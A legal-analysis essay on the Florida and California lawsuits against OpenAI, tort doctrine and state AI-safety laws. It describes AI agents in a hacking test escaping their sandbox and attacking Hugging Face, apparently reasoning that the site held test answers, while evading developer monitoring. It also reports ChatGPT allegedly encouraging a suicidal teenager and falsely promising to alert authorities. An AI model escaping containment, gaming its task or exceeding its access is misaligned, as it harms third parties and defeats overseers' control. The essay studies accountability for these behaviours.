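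OpenAI told The Washington Post in July 2024 that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. Florida quotes a member of the team that tests for catastrophic risks, who called the process "squeezed", but omits that the same person told the newspaper a week had been enough to complete the tests.

If Florida proves its version, it will have shown that OpenAI took less care because a rival was about to move. OpenAI could hardly say it was powerless, since no one else could release GPT-4o and waiting would have lost it some publicity and perhaps some customers. Uber's engineers were in much the same position when they switched off their test car's emergency brake.

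The state would still have to connect the short testing to the deaths. The team whose work was "squeezed" looked for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons, so another month of its tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would answer a suicidal teenager. The staff whom Altman allegedly overruled wanted to test more generally for harm to users, which is more relevant to the deaths. But Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length, died in April 2025, eleven months after the launch, so longer tests would have helped him only if they had led OpenAI to change the model.

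Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released about two weeks after Raine's death and soon withdrew. To use this fault in Raine's case, the state needs evidence that the model was already too agreeable before the update.

### OpenAI's response and the choice of court

OpenAI did not immediately answer a request for comment on the day of the lawsuit, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). It first transferred the case to federal court. OpenAI argued that the case was a federal matter because Florida had cited a federal law on children's online privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state replied that it was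 suing only under Florida law and had cited the privacy law to show that OpenAI's practices were unfair. It called the company's arguments "frivolous", according to the Mealey's article *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

Florida won this dispute in September, when the federal judge found that the court had no jurisdiction and sent the suit back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

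OpenAI's defence in three other lawsuits, over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, suggests how it may defend itself in this one. The gunman, Phoenix Ikner, killed two people. According to the complaint, he had asked ChatGPT how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, and minutes before the attack it told him how to operate his handgun. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company denied being liable for criminals' use of factual information and said that ChatGPT is not a product. If the Florida court accepts the second argument, the two strict liability counts will probably fail, because strict liability applies to products, but the negligence counts could survive. A victim's widow has also had to answer a free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.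 Prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation, which began after they read Ikner's chat logs, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

Once the case was back in state court, Florida used OpenAI's newer statements against the company. On 28 September, the state asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that the defendants had publicly endorsed such a step and "asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus asked his crew to do. James Uthmeier, the attorney general, said that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

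This is clever but not quite fair, because a factory owner who asks for a pollution limit on every factory has not agreed to be the only one who obeys it. However, OpenAI's chief scientist had written three weeks earlier that the company would hold back alone if necessary, so OpenAI can't object to every restriction that doesn't bind its rivals.

### Harms of the kind that made the conduct risky

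American courts generally hold careless people liable only for the kinds of harm that made their conduct careless. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs, gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The child drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

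Altman's remarks about extinction are weak evidence for the same reason. Florida argues in paragraph 268 that ChatGPT's design is defective partly because Altman himself thinks AI could end the human race. That possibility may be a good reason not to build AI, but it has not happened, so it has not injured anyone in Florida. Even if releasing ChatGPT was wrong because it might wipe out humanity, a user's suicide would not be the harm that made the release wrong.

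The rule depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Altman's warnings cover every death in the complaint if the danger is "AI hurts people", but no warning could have covered "GPT-4o helps Adam Raine to die". Courts look for a description between these extremes. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a man's trenching machine hit an underground electric cable where the power company had marked the ground as safe. The Supreme Court of Florida held that the company did not have to foresee exactly how he would get hurt, only that careless marking was likely to cause injuries of that general kind.

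The deaths in Florida's complaint can reasonably be described as cases where a chatbot gave dangerous help or encouragement to someone who talked about hurting himself or others. Bad advice about crimes is a danger of that kind, unlike a superhuman machine with its own goals or a new pathogen.

A defendant can be liable for an unlikely harm if that kind of harm was foreseeable. In 1951 oil leaked from a ship into Sydney Harbour, caught fire and damaged two other ships. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), the Privy Council in London found the ship's operator liable although the risk of fire had been small, because a competent engineer would have recognised the risk and could easily have stopped the leak. Likewise, OpenAI need not have thought that any particular conversation would end in a death to be liable. If a chatbot has 500 million users and a one-in-a-million chance of contributing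 to the death of each, its maker should expect it to contribute to 500 deaths.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

Florida says several times that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" killers. The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman murdered 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and a victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against helping terrorists. They argued that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State used their services to recruit and raise money, had done too little to stop it, and had recommended its posts to users.

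The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had treated the Islamic State much as they treated everyone else, and the relatives had not shown that the companies gave any special help with the nightclub attack. If general awareness of misuse had been enough, the companies would have been liable for every Islamic State attack anywhere in the world. The court contrasted them with a drug company that had good reason to know what a small-town doctor was doing with its morphine, because it had mailed him far more than he could have used lawfully.

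Under that test, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 might give advice on crimes does not make the company Ikner's accomplice. The statement shows that OpenAI knew some users might misuse the model, but not that anyone there knew of Ikner's plans. The company might be an accomplice if staff had read his messages and left his account open, but Florida doesn't allege that they did.

*Taamneh* weakens the lawsuit less than this suggests, because none of Florida's ten counts is for aiding and abetting. The decision interprets a federal law on terrorism, whereas negligence under Florida law requires that the harm was foreseeable, not that the defendant consciously took part in a crime. If a hotel leaves its master keys on the front desk and a thief uses them, the hotel can't excuse itself by blaming the thief, because the risk of theft is what made leaving the keys there careless. The sentence in the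 GPT-4 report is therefore fairly good evidence of negligence, though poor evidence of complicity.

ChatGPT also differs from Twitter in that it composed its answers to Ikner, while Twitter carried messages that members of the Islamic State had written. OpenAI can reply that any manual contains the same facts about handguns, which is probably why it stresses factual information in the other lawsuits. That reply is weaker for Raine, because Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and wrote his suicide note.

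### The allegations that fit the harms

The table compares what each warning described with the harms Florida alleges. It includes some evidence that the state did not use or used for another purpose.

| Evidence of what OpenAI knew | Danger described | Pleaded harm that it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's remarks of 2015 | Extinction | None |
| Altman's remarks reported in 2023 | Pathogens and hacking | None |
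| GPT-4 report, the sentence Florida quotes | Advice on crimes | Violence |
| GPT-4 report, parts Florida does not quote | Self-harm, planning of attacks, loss of skills | Suicide, violence, cognitive decline |
| Requests for more time to test GPT-4o | Flaws and harm to users | Possibly all of them |
| MIT Media Lab study of 2025 | Loneliness and emotional dependence | Addiction |

Florida missed its best evidence in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI also wrote there that an early version of the model could encourage self-harm and produce material useful for planning violence, and that people who depended on the model might lose important skills. It named "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" as a particular concern. Florida alleges that fourteen months later the company cut its testing so it could launch a day before Google.

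OpenAI can partly answer this. The early version had not completed the company's safety training, and OpenAI reported that the finished model refused dangerous requests far more often. A manufacturer that finds a fault, reduces it and tells the public has behaved better than one that never looked. But OpenAI still knew what kind of harm to look for in GPT-4o, which makes a shortened test harder to excuse.

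Florida cites the MIT study to show that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The state does not mention that OpenAI's own researchers worked on the study. Participants could choose how much time to spend, so lonely people may have used ChatGPT more, but the results gave the company a reason to investigate. Altman also wrote on X in August 2025 that OpenAI had been tracking people's attachment to particular models for about a year, and that it did not want its AI to reinforce the delusions of fragile users. That post is much closer to the harms in the complaint than his warnings about the end of the world are.

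Some of the stronger allegations don't depend on Altman's warnings. A jury can compare what OpenAI and ChatGPT said with what happened, without deciding what Altman believed about the risk of extinction. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", while Florida says that the free version did not check anyone's age. The state also alleges that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking, who later killed himself, that it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, and that it then did not.

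The allegation about GPT-4o's testing is the most likely to make Altman personally liable, because it describes one decision, a reason for it and people who objected. But it covers only some of the victims. Florida names Raine, Enneking and three others as users of GPT-4o, but not Ikner, so for the university shooting the state has to rely more on the general risk that ChatGPT would advise criminals.

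### Whether the lawsuit will teach companies to stay silent

A chief executive who reads the complaint might conclude that Altman shouldn't have warned about AI in public. If juries treat a company's warnings as confessions, its lawyers will advise it to stop giving them, and the public will learn less about the dangers. American courts already try to avoid a similar problem. If a shopkeeper repairs a broken step after a customer falls, courts generally don't let the customer use the repair to prove negligence, partly because shopkeepers might otherwise leave their steps broken.

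A judge could simply exclude Altman's most colourful remarks. Courts may exclude evidence whose power to prejudice a jury greatly exceeds its value as proof. His 2015 quip about the end of the world seems a good candidate, since it is almost no help in deciding whether ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

The GPT-4 report is a harder case. Outside researchers need detailed, honest reports like this one, but its detail and honesty also make it the best evidence of what OpenAI knew. No rule like the one about repairs protects it, because a shopkeeper who repairs a step has learned from an accident, whereas a company that describes a danger in advance still has time to do something about it.

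Staying silent is also risky. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company which publicly discloses a danger has a 50 per cent chance of losing a later lawsuit for $100 million, an expected cost of $50 million. If it says nothing and the danger stays secret, its chance of losing falls to 30 per cent and the expected cost to $30 million. But if the concealment is exposed, an angry jury is 70 per cent likely to award $300 million, an expected cost of $210 million. Silence is then cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below about 11 per cent. American tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking for decades, and in 2006 a federal judge, relying partly on their internal documents, found that they had committed fraud.

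Protecting whistleblowers makes exposure more likely. Florida cites a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which current and former employees of AI companies said that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them well enough. Those laws mainly cover reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. So a researcher who reveals that her employer halved its testing time may have no protection.

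A company could avoid having secrets to expose by never investigating. The "should have known" standard in Florida's consumer law is meant for such a company, which can owe penalties based on what a reasonable developer would have found out. But courts judge what a reasonable developer would know partly by what the industry and outside researchers have published. If one company stops publishing, its rivals' reports still count against it, but if they all stop, each can more plausibly say that nobody knew.

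Mandatory disclosure would close most of this gap, because a company gains nothing by declining to volunteer information it must report anyway. American carmakers have had to send regulators data on deaths and injuries since the scandal over Firestone tyres in 2000. The law would also have to require testing, or companies will have less to report. It would have to cover ordinary harms such as suicide too, since a rule limited to catastrophes would have missed most of what Florida is suing over.

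A seller who clearly warns customers about a danger has a defence to a failure-to-warn claim, so the law already rewards that kind of candour. Altman warned interviewers and blog readers about superhuman machines, but a parent in Florida could not have learned from those warnings what ChatGPT might say to a depressed teenager. Nor would the parent learn much from the app's notice that it can make mistakes. Using Altman's public warnings against him may discourage such warnings, but it gives OpenAI no reason to hide dangers from its customers.

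Lawmakers could do more to protect candour without excusing the harm. After a plane crash in the United States, the parties to a lawsuit may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's official report as evidence, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate with investigators. Families can still sue and prove their case with maintenance records and witnesses. A similar rule for AI could keep required safety reports out of court while letting Florida use the test results, the launch schedule and messages from the staff who asked for more time.

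## California v. OpenAI: a foreseeable incident and the reply that every laboratory has the problem

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack by AI, a kind of harm the company had long warned about. California can therefore point to a warning and a harm of the same kind, whereas Florida had to connect remarks about extinction with suicides and shootings.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. Staff had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, in what OpenAI intended as a sealed environment. They got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's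 AI Law*, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 actions in two and a half days.

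### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and in the weeks before the attack "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. He blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

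The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The California Attorney General's press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

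California also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the company and the foundation that controls it. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, they would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either penalty.

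Public nuisance is a promising claim against one contributor among many. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside houses. The court required proof that each company actually knew of the hazard, but a company's contribution only had to be more than negligible or theoretical. The three companies were liable even though other manufacturers had also sold lead paint.

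Florida and California both treat competition as part of the accusation. Florida's Attorney General blames a "quest to win the AI arms race", and California's, Rob Bonta, makes a similar complaint about rapid development. A developer that pleads the "no culpable actor" defence cites the same competitive pressure as its excuse.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that California seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that all the major laboratories had identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He told the Associated Press that the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) also quotes him as saying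 that OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

Pusateri's reply resembles the defence that nobody was to blame, though he didn't say that. It presents something OpenAI did as a condition of the industry. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI was just unlucky that its agents were the first to reach another company.

The reply that every laboratory has the problem has little legal force as a complaint about fairness. A driver stopped for speeding is not excused because other drivers were speeding too. The reply is even weaker as a plea of ignorance, because OpenAI could foresee a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. It also doesn't answer the allegation of deception. California says that OpenAI assured the public it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. If that was untrue, it doesn't matter how other companies run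 their tests.

The reply is more interesting as an argument about care. Pusateri might mean that OpenAI was as careful as its rivals, or that nobody yet knows how to be careful enough.

Some commentators blamed the machines instead, saying the agents had gone rogue. Bonta told reporters that he rejected the notion "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the word "rogue". According to Common Dreams, she said people were confusing autonomy with faulty reward functions, the rules developers use to score a model's behaviour, on a task that the AI "was directed and given access to do". If she is right, the agents did roughly what their training encouraged, and the people who set the task and the scoring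 are the ones to question.

### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast a forecast of bad weather, and other tugs that heard it took shelter. Neither the *Montrose* nor the *Hooper* had a working receiver. Their owner could fairly say that most tug companies did not supply radios.

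In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but held that an industry cannot set its own standard because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that nobody is excused for omitting them just because everyone else omits them too.

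This rule matters especially in a race, because competition would lower the legal standard if that standard were common practice. Suppose five laboratories each have people review all of their riskiest tests. One cuts its reviews to 80 per cent to save time, and the other four follow to keep up. If the law required only what is normal, none of them would be legally careless, and the next cut would start from 80 per cent. Hand's rule prevents this because it lets a court judge the whole industry by what it could reasonably have done.

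OpenAI's precautions may have been normal for July 2026. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But outsiders know little about the rest of the industry. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures.

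Hand's decision was also narrower than his famous sentence. Suitable radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and one tug company already supplied them, so he didn't have to decide what an owner should have done about storms before radio existed.

### The best case for OpenAI

OpenAI can argue that it was in that position. Nobody knows how to make a very capable model stay within its instructions, and the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, had worked there on what would happen once models could break through the systems around them to reach their goals. Herbert-Voss told KQED that this was "a really difficult problem to defend against". If no safer practice existed, OpenAI was not careless in failing to follow one.

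OpenAI was also testing for a good reason, unlike Uber's engineers, who switched off a brake to make their car look good. A developer that never measures how well its model can hack may release something far more dangerous than it realises. In Hand's formula, the burden of a precaution includes whatever people lose by taking it, and a ban on such tests would deprive the public of some knowledge it needs.

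These points are serious, but they mostly concern why the agents tried to escape. A laboratory can secure and track samples of a virus even if no vaccine exists. OpenAI might likewise have noticed that its agents had escaped even if it could not have made them obedient. Hugging Face noticed the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI did not notice it until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI's own safety framework called for continuous monitoring and that the company failed to provide it.

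OpenAI found safer methods once it looked for them, though tightening its security in August took "substantial engineering work" (Fortune, 2026). The work involved doesn't make a precaution unavailable, but a court would weigh it against the risk. The rule that keeps later repairs out of evidence has an exception for defendants who claim that no repair was possible. If OpenAI argued that nothing safer existed in July, California could show the judge what OpenAI built in August.

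OpenAI could also have delayed the July test. In August a coalition of states demanded that it stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Such a pause would sacrifice less knowledge than a permanent ban. A delay of a few weeks in July would have set OpenAI back against its rivals but done the public very little harm, provided that no unsafe release depended on the result.

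If OpenAI proved that no amount of care would have been enough, it might face a stricter rule. Negligence generally depends on how carefully someone did a thing, and seldom on whether they should have done it at all. For abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, American courts make people pay for the damage even if they took every care. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* applies this rule to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The reply "We all have this problem and none of us can solve it" comes close to describing such an activity. The rule would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which did no physical harm, but it might cover a later attack that shut down a hospital.

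### Notice from earlier incidents

Under the old common-law rule, the general knowledge that dogs can bite did not make an owner liable for a first bite by an apparently gentle dog. But he was liable for the next bite if he knew that the dog had bitten someone before. People can learn from an earlier incident which danger to guard against and where, but they can't learn that from a warning about dogs in general.

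The same is true of a test environment. Suppose OpenAI's engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their environment is badly flawed. Agents escape in 1 test out of 50 if it is flawed, and in 1 out of 10,000 if it is sound. (The numbers are invented.) Before any escape, the engineers should put the chance of at least one in the next 100 tests at about 10 per cent. After one escape, they should be 96 per cent sure that the environment is flawed, and if they change nothing, the chance of another in the next 100 tests rises to 83 per cent.

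An open letter about racing could not have had this effect, because it contains no information about OpenAI's environment. The letter might still explain why an engineer who sees the first escape keeps testing.

California's case depends heavily on what had happened before July and whether OpenAI knew. Bonta said the 80 incidents involved loss of control and access to other people's networks and websites, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). Incidents that happened after the attack on Hugging Face, or that OpenAI discovered only afterward, could not have warned the company of it, so the total does not show how much warning it had. Fortune reported in October that most of the 19 cases OpenAI had published by then dated from May or June. If staff knew of even a few of these before they started the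 July tests, they had the kind of notice that a dog's owner has after its first bite.

OpenAI may have had notice from other incidents too. On 20 July, the day before it announced the attack, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped from its environment and posted material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED describes a test in April in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a sealed system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the request and reached the wider internet. Although Mythos was a rival's model, a careful developer learns from other companies' accidents as well as its own.

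The phrase "ignored or missed" in California's complaint covers two faults. Staff who saw that agents were escaping and carried on may have been reckless, while staff who never looked at the logs would at most have been negligent. OpenAI's internal messages may show which occurred, but California says the company has so far given investigators mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

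OpenAI has had much less basis for claiming surprise since July, and even less since the incident that led to its September pause. If its agents attack a third company in a similar way next year, OpenAI cannot say that nobody expected it.

### What SB 53 covers

California already had a law describing this kind of danger before the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute to" a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful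 human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The attack on Hugging Face was both a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from control. It was far too small to count as a catastrophe under the law, but OpenAI could hardly say that such behaviour had been unimaginable, because it had to publish a plan for dealing with it.

The wording undercuts some familiar excuses. "Foreseeable" does not depend on what a chief executive privately believed, and "material" sets no percentage. "Materially contribute" suggests that a developer need not be the only cause, so it could not ignore a risk just because other people's actions would also play a part. These words determine what a developer must plan for and disclose, but they do not make it liable for a disaster.

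Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. They must also publish information about each new frontier model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

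OpenAI probably did not have to report the July attack under this law. According to KQED, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Whether OpenAI's evaluation fits that exception is open to argument, because OpenAI designed it to bring out hacking and did not ask the agents to escape from OpenAI itself.

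### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the original RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". When another person used a model to do harm, the developer would have been responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

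Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, which it did in 2026. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk. The amendments removed the clause on intervening actors and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
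|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Developer's part in the harm | "Materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No |
| Time limit for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Losing the clause did not make New York's law harsher, because the limit it set on what counted as a developer's harm mattered most while the law could stop a release. California has a similar history. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would also have restricted unreasonably risky releases. He signed SB 53 a year later, after its sponsor had softened it.

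Neither law covers the decision to race. A company can train the most powerful model in the world as fast as it likes, provided that it publishes a framework, which it writes itself, follows it and reports what the law requires. Anthropic's policy does not promise a delay if the race is close and some rival has weak safeguards, and neither state forbids a developer from publishing and following a policy like that. A court would probably find it far-fetched to argue that a release "materially contributes" to a disaster by pushing a rival to hurry, because both laws are about what a developer does with its models.

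The ban that New York dropped would have come closer, since it might have required a developer to hold back a dangerous model even while its rivals went ahead. But it would have applied to one release at a time and would not have covered the pressure each release puts on other developers.

### A lawsuit against the race itself

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. They asked for much more than California did, a halt to further development. They argue in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. They quote the companies' leaders at length and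 cite Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The groups accept Pusateri's premise that every laboratory has the problem but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if a whole industry is doing something nobody can do safely, the whole industry should stop. They list incidents involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder.

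They face bigger obstacles than Bonta does. Private parties who sue under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. A judge may also doubt that a state court should decide whether an entire technology goes forward, and would find it easier to order one company to monitor its tests.

But their lawsuit avoids a difficulty that developers have raised in their defence since 2013. An order would bind all five defendants, so none could say that it would fall behind the other four. Such an order would be close to the coordinated slowdown that the developers' own employees asked the government to prepare for in July, although it would not cover developers in China.
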